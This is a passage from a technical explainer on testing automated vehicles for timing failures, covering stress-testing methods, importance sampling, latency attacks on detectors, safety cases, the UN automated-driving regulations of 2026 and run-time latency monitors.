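The score above measures how much closer the other car could come before the requirement failed. A more direct measure for questions about delay is how much earlier or later events could happen. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes temporal robustness as the largest shift in time that leaves the verdict unchanged.

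Ranking situations by distance can give a different result from ranking them by time. A car 5 m short of the crossing point has 0.33 s to spare at 15 m/s but 1 s at 5 m/s. The two situations would rank equally by distance.

*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) compares two plans for a simulated T-intersection and finds that the plan that keeps the cars farther apart tolerates less timing error. A human-driven car crosses between two automated cars, one faster and one slower. In plan A the blue automated car goes first and the red one last, and in plan B they swap. Plan B has 16.9 units of distance to spare, compared with 8.5 in plan A. But plan A tolerates shifts of up to 10 time steps in each car's movement, and plan B only 8. If all the cars are late by the same amount, neither plan fails, so only differences in timing between the cars matter.

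They then simulated each plan 10,000 times with random disturbances and counted the runs in which cars came too close.

| Disturbance | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Each car up to 8 steps early or late | 0 | 0 |
| Each car up to 10 steps early or late | 0 | 78 |
| Each car up to 12 steps early or late | 57 | 404 |
| Random errors in speed | 20 | 1 |

Plan A is better if the cars may start at the wrong time, and plan B is better if they may drive at the wrong speed. A designer who tested only one kind of error would not learn that the other reverses the ranking. In a further test with speed errors and fixed shifts in the starting times, plan A failed 604 times and plan B once. However, this test favored plan B, because the chosen shifts moved the human-driven and red cars toward each other in plan A and apart in plan B.

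The temporal robustness calculation shifts finished movements in time without rerunning the planner, so it cannot show what an agent would have decided with older information. Testing that effect of delay requires a closed-loop simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score often ends in a crash that would almost never happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the agent's lane at the last moment. No agent could avoid this crash, so the designer learns nothing from finding it. Lee and colleagues' method instead looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. They developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the idea to ships.

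The method treats the search as a Markov decision process in which a program plays against the agent:

1. At each time step, the program picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration.
2. The simulator advances one step and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
3. The program receives the logarithm of the probability as its reward, so an unlikely disturbance costs more.
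4. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the agent avoided a collision.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm repeats this over many runs and adjusts the program's choices to raise the total reward.

The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

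In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) searched for crashes involving a simple simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. In two of three set-ups, the most likely crash they found had a pedestrian turning toward the car, which they considered the pedestrian's fault. In the third, the pedestrian walked across at a steady pace, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road and then had too little time to respond. A designer can fix this timing fault by having the car respond to people approaching the curb. The study also found that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that a tree search needed in the two set-ups where the pedestrian turned toward the car, but 43% in the third.

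### A test on a commercial truck

The crosswalk car was deliberately unsafe, so its faults were easy to find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics, which helped fund and write the study. In a simulated highway scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 m, a typical error along the road was 2 m. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far.

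| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% is the search's success rate, not the truck's crash rate. Judging by log-probability, adaptive stress testing also found far less likely sequences than the diffusion method, whose sequences were about as likely as random ones. Many of the collisions that adaptive stress testing found therefore depended on errors that would hardly ever occur, even though its reward favors likely ones. It also kept finding similar patterns.

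The diffusion method caused only nine collisions, but they were more informative. In four of them, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They set the error sizes as a requirement for sensors rather than measuring a real one, so the results do not show how often such collisions would happen on a road.

The method is known to find similar failures repeatedly and to produce crashes that the vehicle could not have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the reward, and found a wider range of failures.

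### Using the search on delay

None of these driving experiments disturbed timing directly, but the method can be adapted to do so. In each cycle, the program would choose a latency instead of a position error, and its reward would be based on latencies measured on the real vehicle.

Treating slow cycles as independent can underestimate how often they occur in a row. Suppose 1% of cycles are slow. If they were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million, and the search would avoid such runs. If half of all slow cycles were followed by another, the probability would be 0.25%, or 2,500 times as high. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time but let their probabilities depend on the state of the simulation. A tester could include the traffic density and the previous latency in that state to account for slow cycles that occur together.

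Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS. To test timing, the two systems could be the same agent with and without added delay. The search would then skip failures that also happen without the delay and return those that the delay causes.

### Importance sampling

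Finding a likely failure does not show how often failures occur. Random simulation can estimate that, but it wastes most of its runs if failures are rare. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterward. If *p(x)* is the real probability of conditions *x* and *q(x)* the probability used in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ p(x) / q(x)

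where the sum covers only the runs that failed and *N* is the number of all runs.

Suppose a turn fails only when a slow cycle, which happens once in 1,000 turns, coincides with a gap near the threshold, which happens once in 100. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. If the simulation makes each condition occur half the time, a quarter of its runs fail. Weighting each failure by (0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.00004 gives the correct rate, 0.25 × 0.00004 = 0.00001. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Simulating both conditions at their true rates would take about 33 million runs to reach the same precision.

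This example assumes that the tester already knows what causes the failures, but in practice the tester has to find out through simulation. In a common adaptive version, the tester starts with ordinary conditions, keeps the runs that came closest to failing, makes conditions like theirs more common and repeats. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used adaptive importance sampling to estimate the crash probability of a complete driving system on a simulated highway. This method was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation, a much smaller gain than in the example. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) later applied the approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI.

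The estimate can be badly wrong if the simulation neglects one route to failure. Suppose the turn also fails once in 100,000 attempts because the oncoming driver accelerates hard, and the altered simulation leaves that probability unchanged. In 1,000 runs, the tester would almost certainly never see this failure. The estimate would be half the true rate, and its small standard error would not reveal the mistake. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If a run does fail by the neglected route, its weight can be so large that the estimate jumps. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error bounds for a finite number of samples.

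### Scenes that slow the software down

The searches described so far choose a delay and look at its effect. *ADPerf* instead looks for scenes that cause delay. Ordinary recordings contain few such scenes. *ADPerf* replayed a large public dataset through Apollo, which detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 lidar frames.

The tool changes recorded lidar scans in three ways. It adds as many as a few hundred stray points beside each obstacle, places copies of existing obstacles about 3 m from the originals, or moves obstacles up to 0.5 m toward one another. It then measures how long detection takes and estimates which frames the driving software would drop for being late.

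The two detectors tested had different weaknesses. Extra obstacles slowed CenterPoint, which Autoware uses, by 11.5 ms on average and raised its share of dropped frames to about 16%. Extra obstacles did not slow PointPillars, which Apollo uses, but stray points slowed it by up to 6.2 ms. Placing obstacles closer together did not increase dropped frames for either detector. A designer who used one detector's results to choose a stress test for the other would therefore choose the wrong test.

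These delays are small, since a car travelling at 15 m/s moves only 17 cm in 11.5 ms. The dropped frames also had little effect on a standard trajectory predictor, shifting its final predicted positions by at most 0.34 m on average. The detectors never lost more than two frames in a row, so the predictor still had enough recent data.

The outcome was much worse in a closed-loop simulation, where Autoware had to travel 60 m and change lanes. At first it did this in 30 s. When the researchers added four vehicles in the next lane, the share of frames that took over 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe. They traced the failure to the tracking software, which deletes an obstacle that has gone undetected for more than a second. When the obstacle reappeared, it had no history, so the software predicted its motion poorly and the car kept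 replanning. The earlier test on recordings could not have revealed this, because two lost frames are not enough to delete an obstacle.

However, the added vehicles changed the traffic as well as the computing time. Running the same scene with the simulator paused during detection would show whether the car still froze without the delay. The demonstration plausibly explains how a small slowdown can grow, but it covers only one scenario.

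### Deliberate slowdowns

An attacker could also try to slow the software. *ADPerf* cites research on latency attacks against camera and lidar detectors. These attacks generally give the detector many false candidates to sort through, and in the worst case the sorting time grows with the square of the number of candidates.

The main defense is to limit how long any stage may run, as the Munich race car's planner did. A detector with a limit should process the nearest and fastest-approaching objects first, or false candidates could use up the time available for real ones. The car should also check the age of its data and slow down when the data is too old. A simple emergency-braking function on a separate processor and sensor would keep working if the main software fell behind. However, an attacker who cannot cause a late decision may still be able to use these defenses to make the car stop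 in traffic.

Latencies measured during normal driving are a poor guide to this risk because an attacker picks the inputs. Testers should therefore run the car with every stage at its time limit, even if that rarely happens in normal driving.

### When a search finds nothing

Each method answers a different question, and each can miss failures in its own way.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
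|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sweep | The effect of each input near its usual value | Failures that need a combination |
| Sobol indices | Which inputs cause most of the variation | Rare extremes |
| Falsification | That a failure is possible, with an example | Failures away from where the search went |
| Adaptive stress testing | A relatively likely way to fail | Other ways to fail |
| Importance sampling | How often failures occur | Failures in conditions it rarely sampled |

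Random simulation that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After 2,000 runs without a collision, like those of the commercial truck, the collision rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, if the simulated conditions are realistic. A truck that met ten such cut-ins a day could still collide about once every two months. A directed search gives no such limit, because its runs are not a random sample. As Lee and colleagues note, falsification generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

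Testing only the worst conditions can miss failures that occur under milder ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that safety in the worst conditions does not guarantee safety in milder ones for automated driving, after eight autopilots failed to show the consistent behavior such a guarantee requires. For example, a car that stops whenever its data is more than 0.5 s old could pass every test with a 1 s delay and still make a bad turn with a 0.4 s delay.

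*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures found in a simulator often do not occur on the real system. Its method uses a small number of real tests to correct the simulator's predictions, and it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods did. Presumably, a real vehicle can also fail in ways that no search of the simulator would find.

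Testers can check how well a search finds faults by planting one. They could make the planner use data that is 0.8 s old whenever more than ten vehicles are nearby, confirm that this causes a crash in at least one scene, and then run the search without using any information about the fault. If the search misses the planted fault within the available runs, its failure to find other faults is little evidence that there are none.

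## Putting timing assumptions into a safety case

A safety case explains what a search that finds no failures is evidence for. It starts with a claim about what the system does and in which conditions. An argument then explains why that claim follows from smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test results or logs. The case also lists its assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving. Timing assumptions are easy to leave out because they are often hidden in a simulator's settings or in the definition of a measurement.

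### A claim about a crossing pedestrian

A safety case for an automated car might include the claim that, on dry, level city streets in daylight, at up to 10 m/s (22 mph), the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who crosses its path.

The argument starts from the braking distance, which is 10 m for a car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s. If the pedestrian comes into view at least 20 m ahead, the car can travel for another 1.0 s, covering 10 m, before it has to be braking at full strength. The designer allows 0.1 s of that time for the next sensor frame to arrive, 0.6 s for the software and 0.2 s for the brakes, and keeps 0.1 s in reserve.

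| Timing assumption | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes into view at least 2 s before the car would reach them | Survey of sight lines on the permitted streets, with vehicles parked there | A person can step out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead |
| A new frame arrives every 0.1 s | Sensor logs from long drives | The sensor drops frames when it is hot |
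| The software sends a brake command within 0.6 s of capture | Logs from the car's own computer at crowded crossings, with all its usual programs running | A command takes 0.8 s when many people are crossing |
| Timestamps show when the sensor captured the frame | Comparison with an external clock | The sensor driver stamps frames when it publishes them |
| The brakes reach 5 m/s² within 0.2 s | Track tests with worn tires and hot brakes | A worn set takes 0.4 s |
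| The simulator reproduces these delays | The same stops on a track and in simulation | The real car needs 3 m more than the simulated one |

Safety engineers call findings like those in the last column defeaters. Writing them down before testing makes them harder to explain away afterward.

The claim has to specify a limit on latency, not an average. He and Shi measured a mean latency of 0.52 s in Autoware, which is within the 0.6 s allowed for software, but at their 99th percentile of 1.04 s, the car would travel 13.4 m before braking and hit the pedestrian at 5.8 m/s (13 mph). The 0.6 s also has to cover any extra frames the software needs to confirm that it has detected a person. If it needs three frames, the last one arrives 0.2 s after the first, which leaves 0.4 s for computing.

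A designer may be able to resolve a defeater by narrowing the claim instead of replacing the computer. If the software sometimes takes 1.04 s, lowering the speed limit in the claim to 8.9 m/s (20 mph) makes the calculation hold again.

### What the standards contribute

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose the car's main computer freezes just as the pedestrian comes into view. The interval is 1.0 s, because after that the car can no longer stop in time. A backup system that detects the freeze in 0.3 s takes control 0.1 s later and needs another 0.2 s to apply the brakes, so it uses 0.6 s of the interval. At 13 m/s (29 mph), though, braking takes 16.9 m of the 20 m, which shortens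 the interval to 0.24 s and makes the same backup too slow.

The computer can also be late without any fault. If a crowd slows detection to 0.9 s, every program may still be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which come from a function's limits rather than its failure. Developers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger these hazards and search for conditions they don't yet know about. Delay injection and searches for slow scenes can provide evidence for this. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, say that the older functional safety methods are known to be problematic for machine-learning software, and that newer standards such as ISO 21448 are a response to this.

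Some delays don't clearly fall under either standard. If a processor slows down because it is hot, one team may treat the slowdown as a fault and another as a normal limit, and each may expect the other to handle it. A single list of timing assumptions makes this misunderstanding less likely.

UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics that an autonomous product's safety case must address, but leaves most numerical targets to the developer. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. For the pedestrian claim, one indicator could be the share of encounters in which the brake command came more than 0.6 s after capture. If that share rises above its limit, part of the safety case is wrong, even if the car has not hit anyone. The case can use the list of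 assumptions in IEEE 2846 for the pedestrian's movement.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

Regulators have adopted the same approach. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving. *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, reports that twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, and three abstained. UN Regulation No. 185 sets the same technical requirements under a separate treaty, in which countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals.

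Neither takes effect everywhere immediately. Each country still has to decide how to incorporate No. 26 into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

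The rules apply to systems that drive without constant supervision, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. The manufacturer must submit a safety case for each system, showing that it is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules use this structured argument instead of a single performance measure.

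Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a product's life. These procedures should include measuring latency again when an update adds a program to the car's computer.

The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs dates to June 10 also requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. If a manufacturer tested the pedestrian claim in a simulator that pauses during computation, it should therefore say so. Those runs could show that the car chooses to brake, but not that it does so within 0.6 s.

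Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers still have to report on how their systems perform, and each car has to store safety data, including images from 7 s before to 7 s after a recorded event. Those images could show when a pedestrian came into view and when the car slowed. Investigators would also need timestamps from each software stage to find out which part of the system was late.

None of this sets a time limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that one of the drafting group's chairs said in March 2026 that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. Public summaries of the text and its amendments contain some numbers, such as the recording period and a deceleration of 4 m/s² for a fallback stop, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They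 mention no maximum latency or response time, although a summary could omit a value set in an annex. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, gives exact response times for one of its reference drivers.

A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard, either by using a reference driver or by describing the required behavior. The forum may adopt its guidance document in March 2027, and a second phase of drafting runs until January 2029.

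### The case for and against a fixed limit

Two groups criticized the January 2026 draft because compliance with it would be hard to measure. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, told NHTSA that comparing a car with a hypothetical human is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent review, a safety case could become paperwork, with only the manufacturer deciding whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the draft does not define a baseline for the human driver or say how much validation is enough. Setting a maximum latency would partly address both complaints, because an outside tester could check it and a manufacturer would know when its car had passed.

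Any single limit on response time would be wrong for many situations. In the pedestrian example, the car can take 1.0 s to respond at 10 m/s but only 0.24 s at 13 m/s. A limit of 0.5 s would fail some cars that are safe at the lower speed and pass some that are unsafe at the higher speed. Whether a car passed would also depend on where the measurement starts and ends, as it did for DriveVA on the electric van.

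Regulators could instead set a limit on the outcome. For example, they could require a car moving at 10 m/s to stop for a dummy that appears 20 m ahead. The test would include every delay from sensor to brakes without prescribing the software's design, which would suit the Alliance's preference for performance requirements. The public might also support such a test. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human would, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

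Manufacturers can tune their cars to an outcome test, and a track with one dummy does not produce the long delays of a crowded crossing. It would probably be best for regulators to set a few outcome tests with fixed numbers and for each manufacturer to calculate and declare latency limits for its own car. An independent assessor could then compare those limits with logs from busy streets.

### How much testing a delay claim needs

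Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 brake commands come late. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no late command in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials with no late commands. Even one late command makes the requirement much harder to meet.

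| Late commands observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

At ten frames a second, a car records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but the frames are not independent trials. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, with the same number of people for the software to track, and the processor is about as hot. A queue that built up during one slow cycle can also delay the next. If the 50 minutes covered 30 different street scenes, it would be safer to count 30 trials. If none of them produced a late command, the manufacturer could say only that fewer than about 10% of such scenes produce one.

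The trial should therefore match the claim, which is about encounters with pedestrians. A test rig that runs the car's real computer with simulated sensor data could complete 30,000 encounters of 30 s each in 250 hours. The encounters would have to differ in ways that affect latency, such as the number of people, the weather and the background programs. Running 100 scenes 300 times each would mostly provide evidence about those scenes.

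Whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how often the car needs the emergency stop. Popov and colleagues say that matching an average driver in Germany requires an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 hours. If every late command causes a collision and the car needs the stop once every 100 hours, 1 late command in 10,000 means one collision per million hours, a tenth of that accident rate. If the car needs the stop every hour, it means one collision per 10,000 hours, ten times that accident rate.

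Manufacturers can't solve this with test driving alone. To show an accident rate below 1 per 100,000 hours by the same rule, they would need 300,000 hours without an accident, or about 34 years of continuous driving by one car. Software updates make this harder, because results from the old version count for the new one only if the manufacturer can argue that the update did not affect timing.

### Testing a conclusion against unknown values

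Some values in a safety case are impossible to measure accurately before deployment, such as how often a late response ends in a crash. Popov and colleagues, at City St George's, University of London and Intel, vary these values in a model. The exact value doesn't matter if the conclusion stays the same across the plausible range. Otherwise, the model gives the highest value at which the safety case still holds.

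Their simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is traveling above 15 m/s and must brake for a hazard. The transition rates come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it at once or overlook it for a while. The average delay ranges from 0.8 s for fast driving between intersections to 2.9 s for slow driving at them. The "driving policy", which includes planning and any safety monitor, can fail even when the car detects the hazard on time.

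When the car overlooked 1 in 1,000 hazards but otherwise responded perfectly, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was 0.1%. With perfect detection and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. When the researchers varied several values together, changing the share of overlooked hazards or the failure rate after late detection by up to a factor of 100 made no noticeable difference. Only the failure rate after timely detection mattered, so they conclude that accident risk depends mainly on the reliability of the driving policy.

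That conclusion held throughout the range they tested, but the range probably leaves out realistic values for late responses. The model's other rates are per hour. If its failure rates are also per hour, even the highest rate after late detection (10⁻³) means that a 4 s hazard leads to an accident in only about one in a million late detections. In the pedestrian example, by contrast, detecting the person 0.8 s late would turn a safe stop into a collision at about 8.4 m/s (19 mph).

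The same figures show roughly where the conclusion would change. Suppose each hazard lasts 4 s, the car overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards and the policy failure rate is 10⁻⁵. Late detection would then cause as many accidents as policy failures do if about 1 in 9,000 late detections led to an accident. A safety case that used the model would need evidence that the true proportion is lower. Most hazards in the model are ordinary braking, where a late response may be harmless, and its accidents involve only cars, so the model can't support the pedestrian claim without further work.

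### Monitors that detect a broken assumption

A test shows only that an assumption held during the test, but a run-time monitor can keep checking it while the car is driving. For the pedestrian claim, the monitor could compare each frame's capture time with the current time and start an emergency stop if the software has not finished with that frame 0.6 s after capture. The monitor should run on a separate processor, like the simple emergency braking suggested earlier as a defense against deliberate slowdowns.

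The monitor and its fallback also take time. The table shows how late each step can happen after the pedestrian comes into view.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Sensor captures the pedestrian | 0.10 s |
| Software reaches its 0.6 s limit | 0.70 s |
| Monitor, which checks every 0.05 s, detects the overrun | 0.75 s |
| Brakes reach full strength | 0.95 s |
| Car can no longer stop in time | 1.00 s |

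The fallback works here only because the designer kept 0.1 s in reserve. If the monitor waited for a second late frame to avoid false alarms, the brakes would reach full strength at 1.05 s and the car would hit the pedestrian at 2.2 m/s (5 mph). Uber's one-second braking pause in Tempe came from the same trade-off between avoiding false alarms and braking sooner.

The fallback also has to brake hard enough. At 4 m/s², the deceleration in the summary of the UN amendments, the car would still be moving at 4 m/s (9 mph) when it reached the pedestrian. A safety case therefore can't rely on a gentle stop for this claim, though one may be the right response to a failed sensor on an empty road.

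Asking a person to take over would be too slow, because the car reaches the pedestrian 2 s after they come into view. Four countries and a European road safety group have proposed a change to the UN rules that would require the car to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" when a person doesn't have enough time to take over (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This could mean stopping in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. On a highway, a stop from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 112 m, so the backup's sensing and steering must keep working for that long.

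Other assumptions need a milder fallback. If parked vans cut the sight distance to 12 m, the car can keep its 1.0 s response time by slowing to 7 m/s (16 mph). Slowing from 10 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 1.5 s and about 13 m, so the monitor has to detect the vans before the car reaches them.

A monitor can't make a design workable if the system often violates its timing assumptions. On He and Shi's vehicle, more than 5% of cycles would exceed the 0.6 s limit. At ten cycles a second, the monitor would trigger an emergency stop at least once every two seconds on average, so the car could not drive normally.

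This monitor would also miss some broken assumptions, such as late timestamps or, as in Tempe, wrong forecasts made from current data. A second monitor could compare each forecast with what the road user then did and slow the car when the errors are larger than those in the safety case.

Alarms are also useful as safety performance indicators because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but some indicators do this better than others. In a European Commission analysis of SHRP2 crashes, near-crashes and normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis has no comparable result for the age of the data, so a manufacturer would have to check whether its latency alarms predict near-crashes. It should also record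 how far its cars drove and how many pedestrians they met. Consumer Reports notes that crash reports can't show how safe a system is without the miles driven. Likewise, ten late brake commands in 20,000 encounters would defeat the claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, but ten in a million would not.
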